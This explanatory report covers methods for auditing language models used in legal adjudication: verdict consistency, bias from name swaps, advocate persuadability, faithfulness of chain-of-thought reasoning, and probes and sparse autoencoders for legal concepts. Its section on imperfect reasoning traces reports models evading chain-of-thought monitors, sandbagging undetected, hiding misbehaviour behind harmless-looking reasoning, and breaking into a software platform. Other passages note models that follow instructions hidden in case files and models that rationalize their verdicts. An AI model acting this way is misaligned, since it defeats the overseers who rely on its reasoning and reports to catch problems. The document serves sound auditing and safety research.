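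Reasoning about duties needs its own consistency tests. Ozeki and colleagues wrote templates for inferences such as from "must" to "may", and filled them with sensible, absurd and nonsensical content. Most templates had an epistemic counterpart, such as the inference from "certain" to "possible". Without worked examples, GPT-4o judged 84 per cent of the normative inferences correctly and 94 per cent of the epistemic ones. Part of the gap may come from three disputed patterns that appeared only in the normative set. In one, a duty to tell the truth implies a duty to tell the truth or lie, which standard logic accepts and most people find odd. With one solved example of each pattern, GPT-4o's normative score rose to 97 per cent.

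The models were inconsistent: they had trouble inferring permission from obligation but tended to accept the logically equivalent inference that something not permitted is not obligatory. But some of the questions were flawed. GPT-4o refused to infer "You can choose to take care of your health" from a duty to do so, on the grounds that a duty leaves no choice, and many lawyers would agree. Someone who knows the law should review such questions before an auditor treats a wrong answer as a defect.

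GPT-4o also had trouble with a fallacy that matters in Steven Brooks's case. The 28-gram presumption does not require the court to find no intent when the amount is 20 grams, because the prosecution might prove intent in some other way.

### The same file, run again

A model can also contradict itself on a single question, as it did in some of the cases that JeaniceK and colleagues ran ten times each. Even ten identical verdicts are weak evidence that a case is stable. If a model acquits in one run out of ten on average, the chance that ten runs all end in conviction is

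0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

As a rule of thumb, after n identical verdicts, the true rate of the other verdict could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After a hundred identical verdicts, this upper limit is about 3 per cent. The rule is rougher for ten verdicts, where it gives 30 per cent and an exact calculation gives 26 per cent.

Many systems let the user turn off random word choice, as Ozeki and colleagues did, so that the same file should get the same answer each time. But if "guilty" is only slightly more probable than "innocent", a harmless change of wording may still change the verdict. The auditor should therefore also run several paraphrases of each file. If the verdict varies, that is a good reason to send the case to a judge who has not seen the model's answer.

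### How far a good advocate can move the verdict

A court should change its mind when it hears a good argument, but the result should not depend mainly on who wrote the argument. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this with 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Three of the four also acted as judges, alongside other models. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. The two arguments came from different advocates and were presented in random order.

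Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so if the writing made no difference, each should have won about half the time. For two advocates who won m₁ and m₂ of the n cases they argued against each other, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

The score is 0 if the two advocates do equally well and 0.5 if one of them always wins. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25.

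All 20 judge set-ups were persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pairs, the range was 63 to more than 90 per cent. In most set-ups the widest gap was between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o, so a litigant with an outdated drafting tool could be at a disadvantage.

Suttle and Lillis warn that some judges may get low scores and look independent because they cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. The low score of 63 per cent came from a small model with almost no reasoning enabled. A high score is also ambiguous, because the better advocate may have found a legal point that the other missed. To check for this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If missing points had explained the difference, persuadability should have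 dropped sharply, but it changed little for most judges, which suggests that presentation mattered a good deal.

The appeals had no agreed right answer, so these results do not show how often a skilled advocate can make a model get an easy case wrong. Good advocates also win more often before human judges. A court has to decide how much advantage from skilled advocacy it will tolerate. It could begin by running its own case files through the model with the parties' arguments rewritten at different levels of skill.

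### Words that should not matter

Input attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each part of a file contributed to the result. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied both to networks trained on Bench-Capon's pensioners. With little training data, SHAP correctly showed that a network was neglecting distance and the type of patient. With more data, SHAP gave both facts a high weight, but the network was using them in the wrong way and still got about a third of the distance cases wrong. In Brooks's case, attribution might likewise show that the 47 grams contributed to the result, even if the model had applied the presumption incorrectly.

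*Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024) looks at combinations of words. Its method divides a case into phrases, blanks them out in every possible combination and records the model's confidence in its verdict each time. The joint effect of two phrases is then

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the confidence score. If "threatened" and "took" together give robbery a score of 5, while "took" alone gives 2, "threatened" alone gives 1 and neither gives 0, their joint effect is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. (These numbers are made up.) The researchers sort phrases into relevant, irrelevant and forbidden ones. A forbidden phrase would matter legally if it were about the defendant, but it describes what somebody else did.

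In one case, Andy threatened Bob and took his smartphone, and another person struck Bob. The model correctly predicted a robbery conviction for Andy, based partly on the threat and the taking. But the date, the word "angrily" and the other person's blow also affected its confidence. The study found many such effects in both the English and the Chinese legal model it tested, although both predicted judgments accurately.

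The method needs somewhat more access than ordinary input and output, because the tester has to read confidence scores and blank out the numbers that represent each phrase. The paper's claim that the combinations are the logic the model really uses is too strong, because ten phrases give 1,024 versions of the case, and a formula with a term for every combination can reproduce any 1,024 scores, whatever produced them. The method shows which words change the score. Whether those words should change it is partly a legal question, since "angrily" might be relevant to intent in another case.

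Lawyers can also review the passages that seem to have influenced a model. Namazov and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. They tested faithfulness, or whether the passages actually influenced the predictions, by deleting text and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. If its confidence is 90 per cent with the whole case, 85 per cent with only the extracted passages, and 40 per cent with everything else, then the passages are nearly sufficient for the prediction, and removing them greatly reduces confidence.

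For ten cases about fair trials or private and family life, one legal expert marked the passages that supported a violation. A second expert then assessed those passages and the ones that the two methods had extracted. The extracted passages scored well on faithfulness but differed substantially from the legal experts' reasons. If a classifier relies on legally odd passages, a faithful method should extract them, and the lawyers' disagreement is then evidence against the classifier rather than the method. Ten cases and one expert assessor are too few to show how common the problem is.

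Измерing the quality of explanations also cannot replace testing for discrimination. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tried to make a legal classifier less prone to stereotypes. In all five training runs, the passages SHAP identified became less sufficient on their own for the predictions, while the differences between demographic groups did not shrink. They conclude that auditors have to measure fairness directly.

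### A test set for the 47 grams

A small test set for the Brooks case needs two versions of the file. In the short version, Brooks admits possession, neither side offers evidence about intent, and the prosecution relies on the presumption alone. The full version adds the paraphernalia and his explanation. The model can convict him of either possession with intent to distribute or simple possession.

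| File | Change | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 27 grams | Simple possession |
| Short | Exactly 28 grams | Simple possession, because the presumption requires more than 28 |
| Short | 29 grams | Intent to distribute |
| Short | 47 grams | Intent to distribute |
| Short | 47 grams, with the legal threshold raised to 60 | Simple possession |
| Full | 47 grams, no change | Open, because it depends on whether the court believes Brooks; record how often each verdict occurs |
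| Full | 47 grams, different name | The same as for the unchanged file |
| Full | 47 grams, defence argument first | The same as for the unchanged file |
| Full | 27 grams | Open, because the paraphernalia might still prove intent, but convictions for intent should be no more common than at 47 grams |

The short files test whether the model applies the rule. Most of the full files have no single right answer, but the law still specifies which changes should not affect the judgment. The auditor should change the name everywhere it appears, and should try several names because any one name may suggest age or class as well as ethnic origin.

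Repeated runs of this file would show only how the model treats Brooks. To learn about a court's whole caseload, the auditor needs many different files. Suppose she runs 200 drug cases once with the original names and once with names that suggest a different ethnic origin. These counts are invented:

| | New name: intent | New name: simple possession |
|---|---|---|
| Original name: intent | 96 | 4 |
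| Original name: simple possession | 20 | 80 |

The verdict changed in 4 + 20 = 24 of the 200 cases, so the flip rate p is 24/200 = 12 per cent. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/200) = 0.12 ± 0.045

or about 7.5 to 16.5 per cent. The formula fails when flips are very rare. If there were none at all, it would give an interval of exactly zero, and the 3/n rule would be better.

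To tell whether the names caused a flip rate of 12 per cent, the auditor also has to run the original files a second time without changing anything. If 18 of the 200 verdicts change, the model flips in 9 per cent of cases even when the names stay the same, and most of the 12 per cent could be ordinary instability.

The direction of the flips is more informative. Random flips should go both ways about equally often, but here 20 went against the defendant with the new name and only 4 in his favour. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 650 tests. Convictions for intent rose from 100 to 116, an increase of 8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 3 to 13). The auditor has good evidence that the names affected the verdicts, even though the flip rate was only slightly higher than for unchanged files. She can analyse the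 order of the arguments in the same way.

### What the verdicts cannot settle

Suppose a model gives the expected verdict at 27, 28, 29 and 47 grams. It may have compared each weight with the threshold in the file, or it may have learned from other texts that people with more than an ounce, just over 28 grams, are usually dealers. Either method would produce the same four verdicts. Raising the threshold to 60 grams would distinguish them, because a model that relies on the ounce would still convict Brooks of intent at 47 grams.

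A model that passes this test might still be using a shortcut, such as finding intent whenever the weight exceeds some other number in the file. The auditor could check for that by adding an irrelevant figure. Each new test can rule out a particular explanation, but the auditor has to think of it first, and she has no complete list of possible explanations.

The name test has a similar weakness. If changing the names makes no difference overall, the model may be ignoring them, or it may be harsher on one group in cocaine cases and more lenient on it in cannabis cases. Separating the results by drug would reveal that pattern, but other effects could still cancel out within each drug's results. The model's written reasons might show which explanation is right, and an auditor can test those reasons too, for example by swapping the legal authority they cite.

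## Testing whether the written reasons drive the verdict

A language model can rationalize, writing a sound legal opinion for a verdict it reached on other grounds. An auditor can look for this by changing the legal authority, or a sentence of the reasoning, and checking whether the verdict changes. Researchers have tried both in small experiments on legal cases. Models usually named the right authority, but their verdicts often stayed the same when the authority changed. Some of these results have explanations other than rationalization.

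### How good reasons can be beside the point

Suppose a clerk's note in the Brooks file calls him "obviously a dealer". The note might tip the model towards a conviction, and the model might then write three good paragraphs about the 28-gram threshold without mentioning the note. The model was trained on many texts in which reasons and conclusions fit together, so it can supply suitable reasons for either verdict.

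*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a model's written reasoning did not show how it reached its answer. In one, Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts with example multiple-choice questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning never mentioned the position. In another experiment, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented a step to fit.

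How often models fail to mention such influences depends on the test. Yanda Chen and colleagues put answers into prompts and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Another study found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time. Some researchers warn that these tests can overstate the problem. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before.

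Barez and colleagues propose four conditions that a chain of thought must meet to be a faithful explanation:

| Condition | Meaning | How the Brooks opinion could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step can change the conclusion | The model would convict even after writing that 47 grams is below the threshold |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion rests on the stated reasoning | The model had settled on a conviction and added the reasoning afterwards |
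| Completeness | The text discloses every important cause | The clerk's remark affected the verdict, but the opinion omits it |
| Soundness | The steps meet the standards of logic and law | The opinion treats the presumption as proof that nobody can rebut |

Soundness fits awkwardly in this list, because a model can accurately report the argument it used even when that argument is bad. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by acknowledging that a model can reason badly. An auditor should therefore record legal mistakes separately from signs that the stated reasons were not the real ones.

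The first condition is hard to test. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. The deleted step may still have contributed to the original answer, because the model may have had several routes to it. A changed verdict is also ambiguous. If an edit leaves text that the model would never have written, the verdict may change because the text is strange, not because the missing step mattered.

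### Swapping the legal authority

The cited authority is one step in a legal opinion that is easy to alter. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Saisab Sadhu, Shreeyans Arora and Pratinav Seth keep the facts of a case the same and change the authority they ask a model about. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without consent. They ask in one prompt whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and in another whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles would probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

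Sadhu and colleagues tested seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, but did not test every model on every dataset. Two of the four datasets, ECHR and SCOTUS, come from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court. The table gives the range across models for the main comparison in each dataset.

| Dataset | The model's task | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
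|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Decide whether the facts violate an article | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| SCOTUS | Decide whether an opinion belongs to an area of law | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | Decide whether a nondisclosure agreement contains an obligation | One obligation to another | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | Choose the right holding from five | The name of the cited precedent | 0–21.7% |

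The models named the authority in question in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their answers, as their instructions required. Because these figures contrast with those in the last column, a reader learns little from seeing the right article in an opinion. The gap persisted in the 70-billion-parameter model and in a model trained by its developers for legal reasoning, although Sadhu and colleagues could only reconstruct the latter approximately.

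Each model decided only 30 cases for each comparison. For the model that changed its verdict most often on Articles 8 and 3, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of change runs from 41 to 76 per cent. Most differences between models could therefore be due to chance, and a court should not choose a supplier based on this ranking.

Rewording the ECHR question without altering its meaning, a test of the models' ordinary instability, changed 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of verdicts. Every model changed its verdict more often when the article itself changed, so the models were responding to more than the wording.

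Another control gave a less clear result. When the researchers replaced the article with a made-up authority, 10 to 51.7 per cent of ECHR verdicts changed. Two models responded more to the made-up authority than to Article 3. Some of these changes may reflect sound reasoning rather than instability. Facts cannot violate a law that does not exist, so a careful model should switch from "violation" to "no violation" in every case where it had found a breach of Article 8.

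In a separate test, models followed instructions hidden in case files more often than they changed their verdicts when the legal article changed, so citing the right law doesn't show that an opinion is free from tampering.

### When the verdict ought to stay the same

If the facts violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, "no violation" is the correct verdict under both. Half the cases in the ECHR sample involved no violation of Article 8. Unless many of those violated Article 3, even a perfect judge would have changed the verdict in only about half of all cases. The figures of 31.0 to 58.6 per cent are therefore less damning than they first appear.

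Sadhu and colleagues address this by selecting cases in which the correct answers differ, for example because the court found a violation of exactly one of the two articles. A perfect judge would change the verdict every time. The models did so in 21.4 to 53.3 per cent of ECHR cases, 33.3 to 66.7 per cent of SCOTUS cases, and 50 to 66.7 per cent of nondisclosure agreements, though the last range is based on only 10 to 12 documents per model.

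This is the best evidence in the study that verdicts depend too little on the authority. It still mixes unfaithful reasoning with ordinary mistakes. The two verdicts differ if the model gets both questions right or both wrong. If it has a chance q of getting each one right, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that the verdicts differ is

q² + (1 − q)²

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time would give different verdicts in 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 per cent of cases. It could consult the article every time and still give the same verdict in almost a third of cases, because it sometimes applies the article wrongly. Tossing a coin for each verdict would produce a difference in 50 per cent of cases. The ECHR results are low by either comparison, but 68 per cent is a fairer benchmark than 100.

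CaseHOLD has the lowest figures and provides the weakest evidence of unfaithfulness. The model reads an excerpt from a US decision with the holding blanked out. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. If the excerpt contains enough to identify the holding, a good lawyer would choose the same one whatever the precedent was called. They accept that the name may have been redundant rather than ignored.

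Likewise, removing the drug statute's section number should not change the verdict on Steven Brooks if the file still states the rule, but raising the threshold to 60 grams should change it if the prosecution relies on the presumption alone. To test whether a model applies the law, an auditor therefore has to change what the law requires and work out beforehand which verdicts that should affect.

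### Reading the verdict before the model announces it

A model that rationalizes might settle on a verdict first and find an authority later. To look for this, Sadhu and colleagues estimated the model's leaning at the end of each sentence. They used a method called the logit lens, which takes the activations at one position and applies the step that a model normally uses to choose its next token:

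P = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the list of activations, LN rescales it, W converts the result into a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the researchers compare the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". They count the model as leaning towards an answer only if that answer is at least 1.5 times as probable as the other. The commitment step is the first sentence from which the label stays the same until the end.

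These invented figures show how the rule works:

| Sentence | YES | NO | Larger ÷ smaller | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | None |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | YES |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | None |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | NO |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | NO |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | NO |

The model leans towards "YES" at sentence 2 but commits to "NO" at sentence 4. If sentence 6 had no label, the case would have no commitment step, so the researchers would exclude it from the commitment statistics.

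No model committed to a verdict before it first named the authority. This is little evidence against rationalization, because the models typically named the authority in their opening sentence and the first reading came at the end of that sentence. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that this limit of the measurement may explain the result. An auditor could also take a reading before the model writes anything. JeaniceK and colleagues mention research on other subjects in which a probe predicted the final answer at that point.

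The ECHR readings are also less direct than the others. "Violation" and "no violation" each take several tokens, so the researchers sorted the 200 most likely next tokens by keyword. When they removed a correction for how common the keywords were, the commitment step moved in 8 of 30 cases. The method may reveal a pattern across many cases, but it is poor evidence of exactly when a model committed to a verdict in a single case.

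Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the models first recite the authority, because legal texts usually do, and then decide mostly on the facts. This is only a hypothesis, because none of the tests altered a model's internal representation of the authority during reasoning.

### The 47 grams, sentence by sentence

In their ARENA project, JeaniceK and colleagues examined the reasoning text itself. They focused on the 18 ambiguous cases because a change in the reasoning is most likely to matter there.

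In the first method, resampling, the researchers replaced one sentence of a finished chain of thought with an alternative from the same model, let the model continue from there and recorded the new verdict. Repeating this many times shows how much the sentence affects the verdict. For example, if 80 of 100 continuations end in "innocent" with the original sentence and 45 of 100 do with replacements that mean something else, the original sentence raises the share of "innocent" verdicts by 35 percentage points. Continuations from the original sentence provide a baseline, since verdicts can vary even when the sentence stays the same.

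With a 70-billion-parameter model and 100 runs per case, replacing some sentences made the verdict highly unstable, while replacing others had little effect. The influential sentences mostly recalled facts, whereas in earlier research on mathematics they more often planned the next steps or reconsidered a mistake. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that the tasks explain the difference, because a judge must combine many facts while a mathematical proof depends on the order of its steps. Their result fits the idea that models decide legal cases mostly on the facts, though it comes from different models and a different kind of case.

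An auditor should not accept a map of a model's attention as proof of what drove a verdict. Inspecting attention takes much less computation than resampling, and some tools display it as a coloured map that can appear to show which sentences mattered. But the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its importance under resampling was only r = 0.23, so attention accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in importance. Most attention went to recent sentences.

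For a third test, the researchers removed one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of the words in each later sentence changed. They then linked the sentences with the strongest connections. In one run of the Brooks case, the chain goes as follows:

1. Sentence 3 states the 28-gram threshold and says that Brooks exceeds it.
2. Sentence 17 asks whether 47 grams, especially with the paraphernalia, shows intent to distribute.
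3. Sentences 18 and 19 give Brooks's explanation and the prosecution's answer.
4. Sentence 24 says that his heavy use and financial situation might support his account.
5. Sentence 25 notes that nobody has produced evidence of actual sales.
6. Sentence 26 leans towards "innocent" because the evidence is not conclusive.

Some of the links in this apparent argument may be superficial. Sentences 3 and 19 both begin "The prosecution says" and mention the threshold. Removing sentence 3 may make sentence 19 less probable only because the model tends to repeat phrases. The model also restated the facts several times, so removing a fact from the file mostly affected the sentences that repeated it.

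Whether or not the linked sentences produced the verdict, they do not legally justify it. Sentence 3 describes 28 grams as the "threshold for rebutting the claim of personal use", which reverses the rule, since it is Brooks who has to rebut the presumption. None of the linked sentences states what he must do to rebut it or whether he has done so. The reason they give for acquitting him is that the prosecution's evidence is inconclusive, which would be a good reason only if the presumption no longer applied.

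### Forcing an early verdict

The same team also interrupted the model after each sentence, added "VERDICT:" and recorded the logit difference between "innocent" and "guilty", which is positive if the model would acquit at that point.

In the Brooks case, the difference swung sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence that summed up the large quantity and the paraphernalia. It returned to about neutral after the next sentence, which gave Brooks's explanation that the scale was for his diet and the bags were for food. Large shifts could occur even in the last few sentences, and in some cases the leaning changed from one verdict to the other partway through.

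If the model had settled on a verdict at the start and written the reasons only to justify it, the difference should have stayed fairly constant. JeaniceK and colleagues therefore see signs of "genuine deliberation" in at least some cases. But a model whose verdict simply followed the tone of the latest sentence would produce similar swings. The interruption is also artificial, since the model has to give a verdict at a point where it would normally have continued. And even if the written facts do affect the verdict, something the text omits may affect it as well. An auditor could check this by changing Brooks's name, keeping the reasoning the same and comparing the two sets of readings.

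The team then tried to measure the leaning without interrupting the model. They used data from 16 cases to train probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict the logit difference at each sentence. On cases not used in training, the best type of probe matched the forced verdict of "innocent" or "guilty" in up to 95 per cent of sentences. Other researchers have trained probes for a separate task, finding legal factors.

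One type of probe scored only 24 per cent, apparently because it gave the same answer every time. If so, always giving the opposite answer would have scored about 76 per cent. The best probe clearly beat that figure, but a simple linear probe, at 72 per cent, did not. The probes did about as well on ambiguous cases as on clear ones, but their results on other kinds of judgment were mixed to poor.

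A successful probe shows that an observer can read the model's current leaning from its activations, but not why the model leans that way. Because the probe was trained to predict the forced verdict, it also has the weaknesses of that test.

In this five-day project, the researchers ran resampling mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model and the other tests on smaller ones. In the examples they examined closely, the methods mostly identified different sentences as important. The researchers could not tell whether the methods or the models caused this disagreement. An auditor can reuse the methods, but should run them all on the model the court uses.

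### What an imperfect trace is worth

Newer models may make chains of thought less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer reading its chain of thought is less able to detect what it is doing. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), citing the model's system card, reports that in one evaluation Astra shortened its chain of thought after learning that someone was monitoring it.

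These findings come mostly from tests in which people told Astra to hide something, and none involved legal opinions. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and that OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text. But it concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

The decline may continue. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, lists several reasons to expect it, including training that rewards shorter reasoning and larger models that rely less on written steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they write. They expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor, although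 they call both measures imperfect. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on a later release, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

Training can also make the written reasons less reliable as evidence. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a model's rewards during training depended partly on a monitor that read its chain of thought. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A supplier of court software might cause the same problem by penalizing every mention of a defendant's race during training. The written reasons would look neutral whether or not race still affected the verdict, so an auditor should ask what the supplier rewarded and penalized.

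The text still has value. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading chains of thought can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only a model's actions and outputs. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators relied on such records. Infobae reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's inquiry, wrote that it would have been much harder without them. In 2025, around forty researchers, some of them from OpenAI, had described this kind of monitoring as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety (TNW, 2026).

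Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without being a complete explanation. A monitor needs only some sign of a problem. They also accept that written steps are more likely to affect the answer in difficult tasks that require intermediate results. A model can compare 47 grams with 28 without written working, so a sentence about the comparison may not affect the verdict. Written steps may matter more in a benefit calculation with six dates and three exceptions, so an auditor has to test each kind of task separately.

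The text is also more useful as evidence when it mentions a factor than when it leaves one out. If a model writes that Brooks's neighbourhood suggests he is a dealer, the auditor can test that specific suspicion by removing the address and running the case again. If the text doesn't mention the neighbourhood, she has learned very little about whether it mattered.

Defenders of the universal inscrutability argument would call faithfulness too strict a standard, since people rationalize too. Barez and colleagues reply that investigators can check what people say in critical fields against documents and other evidence, while many users accept a model's reasoning without such a check. They add that researchers are free to inspect a model's activations but not a person's thoughts. Of the 1,000 papers on chain of thought they surveyed, 21.7 per cent made a central claim that relied on the chain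 of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning, as did 3 of the 13 papers on law and finance.

A court can also change the order in which a model works. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare two summaries of a document that said the same thing in different words. The researchers switched the labels stating who or what had written each summary. When they later revealed the true labels, the models revised their rankings in 75 to 85 per cent of cases. Even when a label had not changed the ranking, the model's explanation of the ranking was very different.

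The researchers then made the models write notes with quotations, locked the notes, and allowed the models to score only from those notes. Revisions fell to between 5 and 22 per cent. The five models were small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. No one tested the method on legal cases. A court could adapt it by having the model record a finding on each disputed question about Brooks, with the passages that support it, before asking for a verdict. The model could still slant its notes towards a result, but Brooks's lawyer would have a fixed set of findings to compare with the file.

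## Locating legal concepts inside a model

Researchers can look for a legal concept inside a model by checking whether the model's activations differ between texts that do and do not express the concept. Zhang and Ashley found such differences for all 26 factors in the CATO catalogue of trade secret law. But a program that only counted words could also tell the texts apart, so the differences may reflect each factor's usual vocabulary rather than the legal concept. The study also did not test whether a model would use the factors to decide a case.

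### Linear probes

Factor F16 concerns whether someone could reverse-engineer the secret, and F25 concerns whether the defendant did. To find out whether a model's activations contain information about F16, an auditor can collect passages that express it and passages that do not, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer. She then trains a probe to tell the two groups apart using only the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the model as a function f that turns a text into an output, and the probe as a function g that predicts some property of the text from the activations at one layer of f. Training adjusts g and leaves f unchanged.

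A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With only three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and the probability is about 73 per cent. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, choose the weights by minimizing

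Σ log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 if the passage has the property and −1 if it does not. The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong, and the second discourages large weights.

Researchers have to test a probe on passages it was not trained on, because a linear probe with more weights than training passages can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. Zhang and Ashley had 3,932 training passages, while Qwen3-8B, one of the models they studied, has 4,096 activations per token, each of which gets a weight in the probe.

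### What AUC measures

Zhang and Ashley score their classifiers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, define it as the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to an example with the property than to one without it. Suppose a probe gives three F16 passages scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four other passages scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one F16 passage and one other. The F16 passage has the higher score in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so

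AUC = 11/12 ≈ 0.92

Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on a cut-off. If the auditor counted every score above 0.5 as F16, this probe would miss one F16 passage and wrongly flag one passage that is not F16.

### The 26 factors in three models

Real cases usually contain several factors. To study them separately, Zhang and Ashley had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each about one factor. For example, a passage for F19 (the plaintiff took no security measures) describes a company that keeps its specifications on a shared drive without access controls. Other passages vary the industry, the type of information or the style. A second model labelled every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers kept a passage only if this check confirmed its intended factor and any other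 factor in it followed from that one. The final set has 6,992 passages that express a factor, with 217 to 324 per factor, and 901 that express none.

In a human audit of 220 random passages, with the model's labels hidden, the human and model labels agreed on 217 (98.6 per cent). The sample had eight passages for each factor and twelve with no factor. This agreement is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, but weak evidence about any single factor. If a tenth of the F16 labels were wrong, a sample of eight would still contain no mistakes about 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸).

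Zhang and Ashley ran the passages through three open models with roughly 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-8B. They recorded the activations about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged them over all tokens except the first. For each factor, they trained probes to distinguish passages about that factor from passages about other factors or none. On 3,961 new passages, the best probe for each factor in each model had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000.

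These are the best results from three layers, and Zhang and Ashley chose among the layers using the test passages themselves. This tends to overstate performance, because the best layer may have scored highest partly by chance. The effect is probably small here, since the best layer typically beat the next best by only 0.011 when they later used single features instead of all the activations. Choo and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing layers on a separate set of examples, as an auditor should.

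### Sparse autoencoders

A probe that combines thousands of activations is hard to inspect, because a single activation can mix several kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which supplied the autoencoders for Gemma, describe two steps:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step turns the activations h into a much longer list of features f, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second step tries to rebuild the activations from the few features that remain. Each feature has a direction, and its strength determines how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. For example, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 rebuilds the activations (3, 4) by itself. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the number of active features:

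loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

The Gemma autoencoders set a feature to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. The Qwen ones, from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), keep only the largest features for each token (100 in the versions Zhang and Ashley used). Training doesn't label any feature as related to trade secrets, so Zhang and Ashley had to search for relevant ones among 16,384 features for Gemma, 32,768 for the smaller Qwen model and 65,536 for the larger one.

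They ranked the features by |AUC − 0.5| on the training passages. A feature with an AUC of 0.05 is as useful as one with 0.95, because its absence signals the factor. They then trained small classifiers, which they call readouts, on the best feature or the best five. The table shows the average test AUC over all 26 factors at the middle layer.

| Features in the readout | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
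|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

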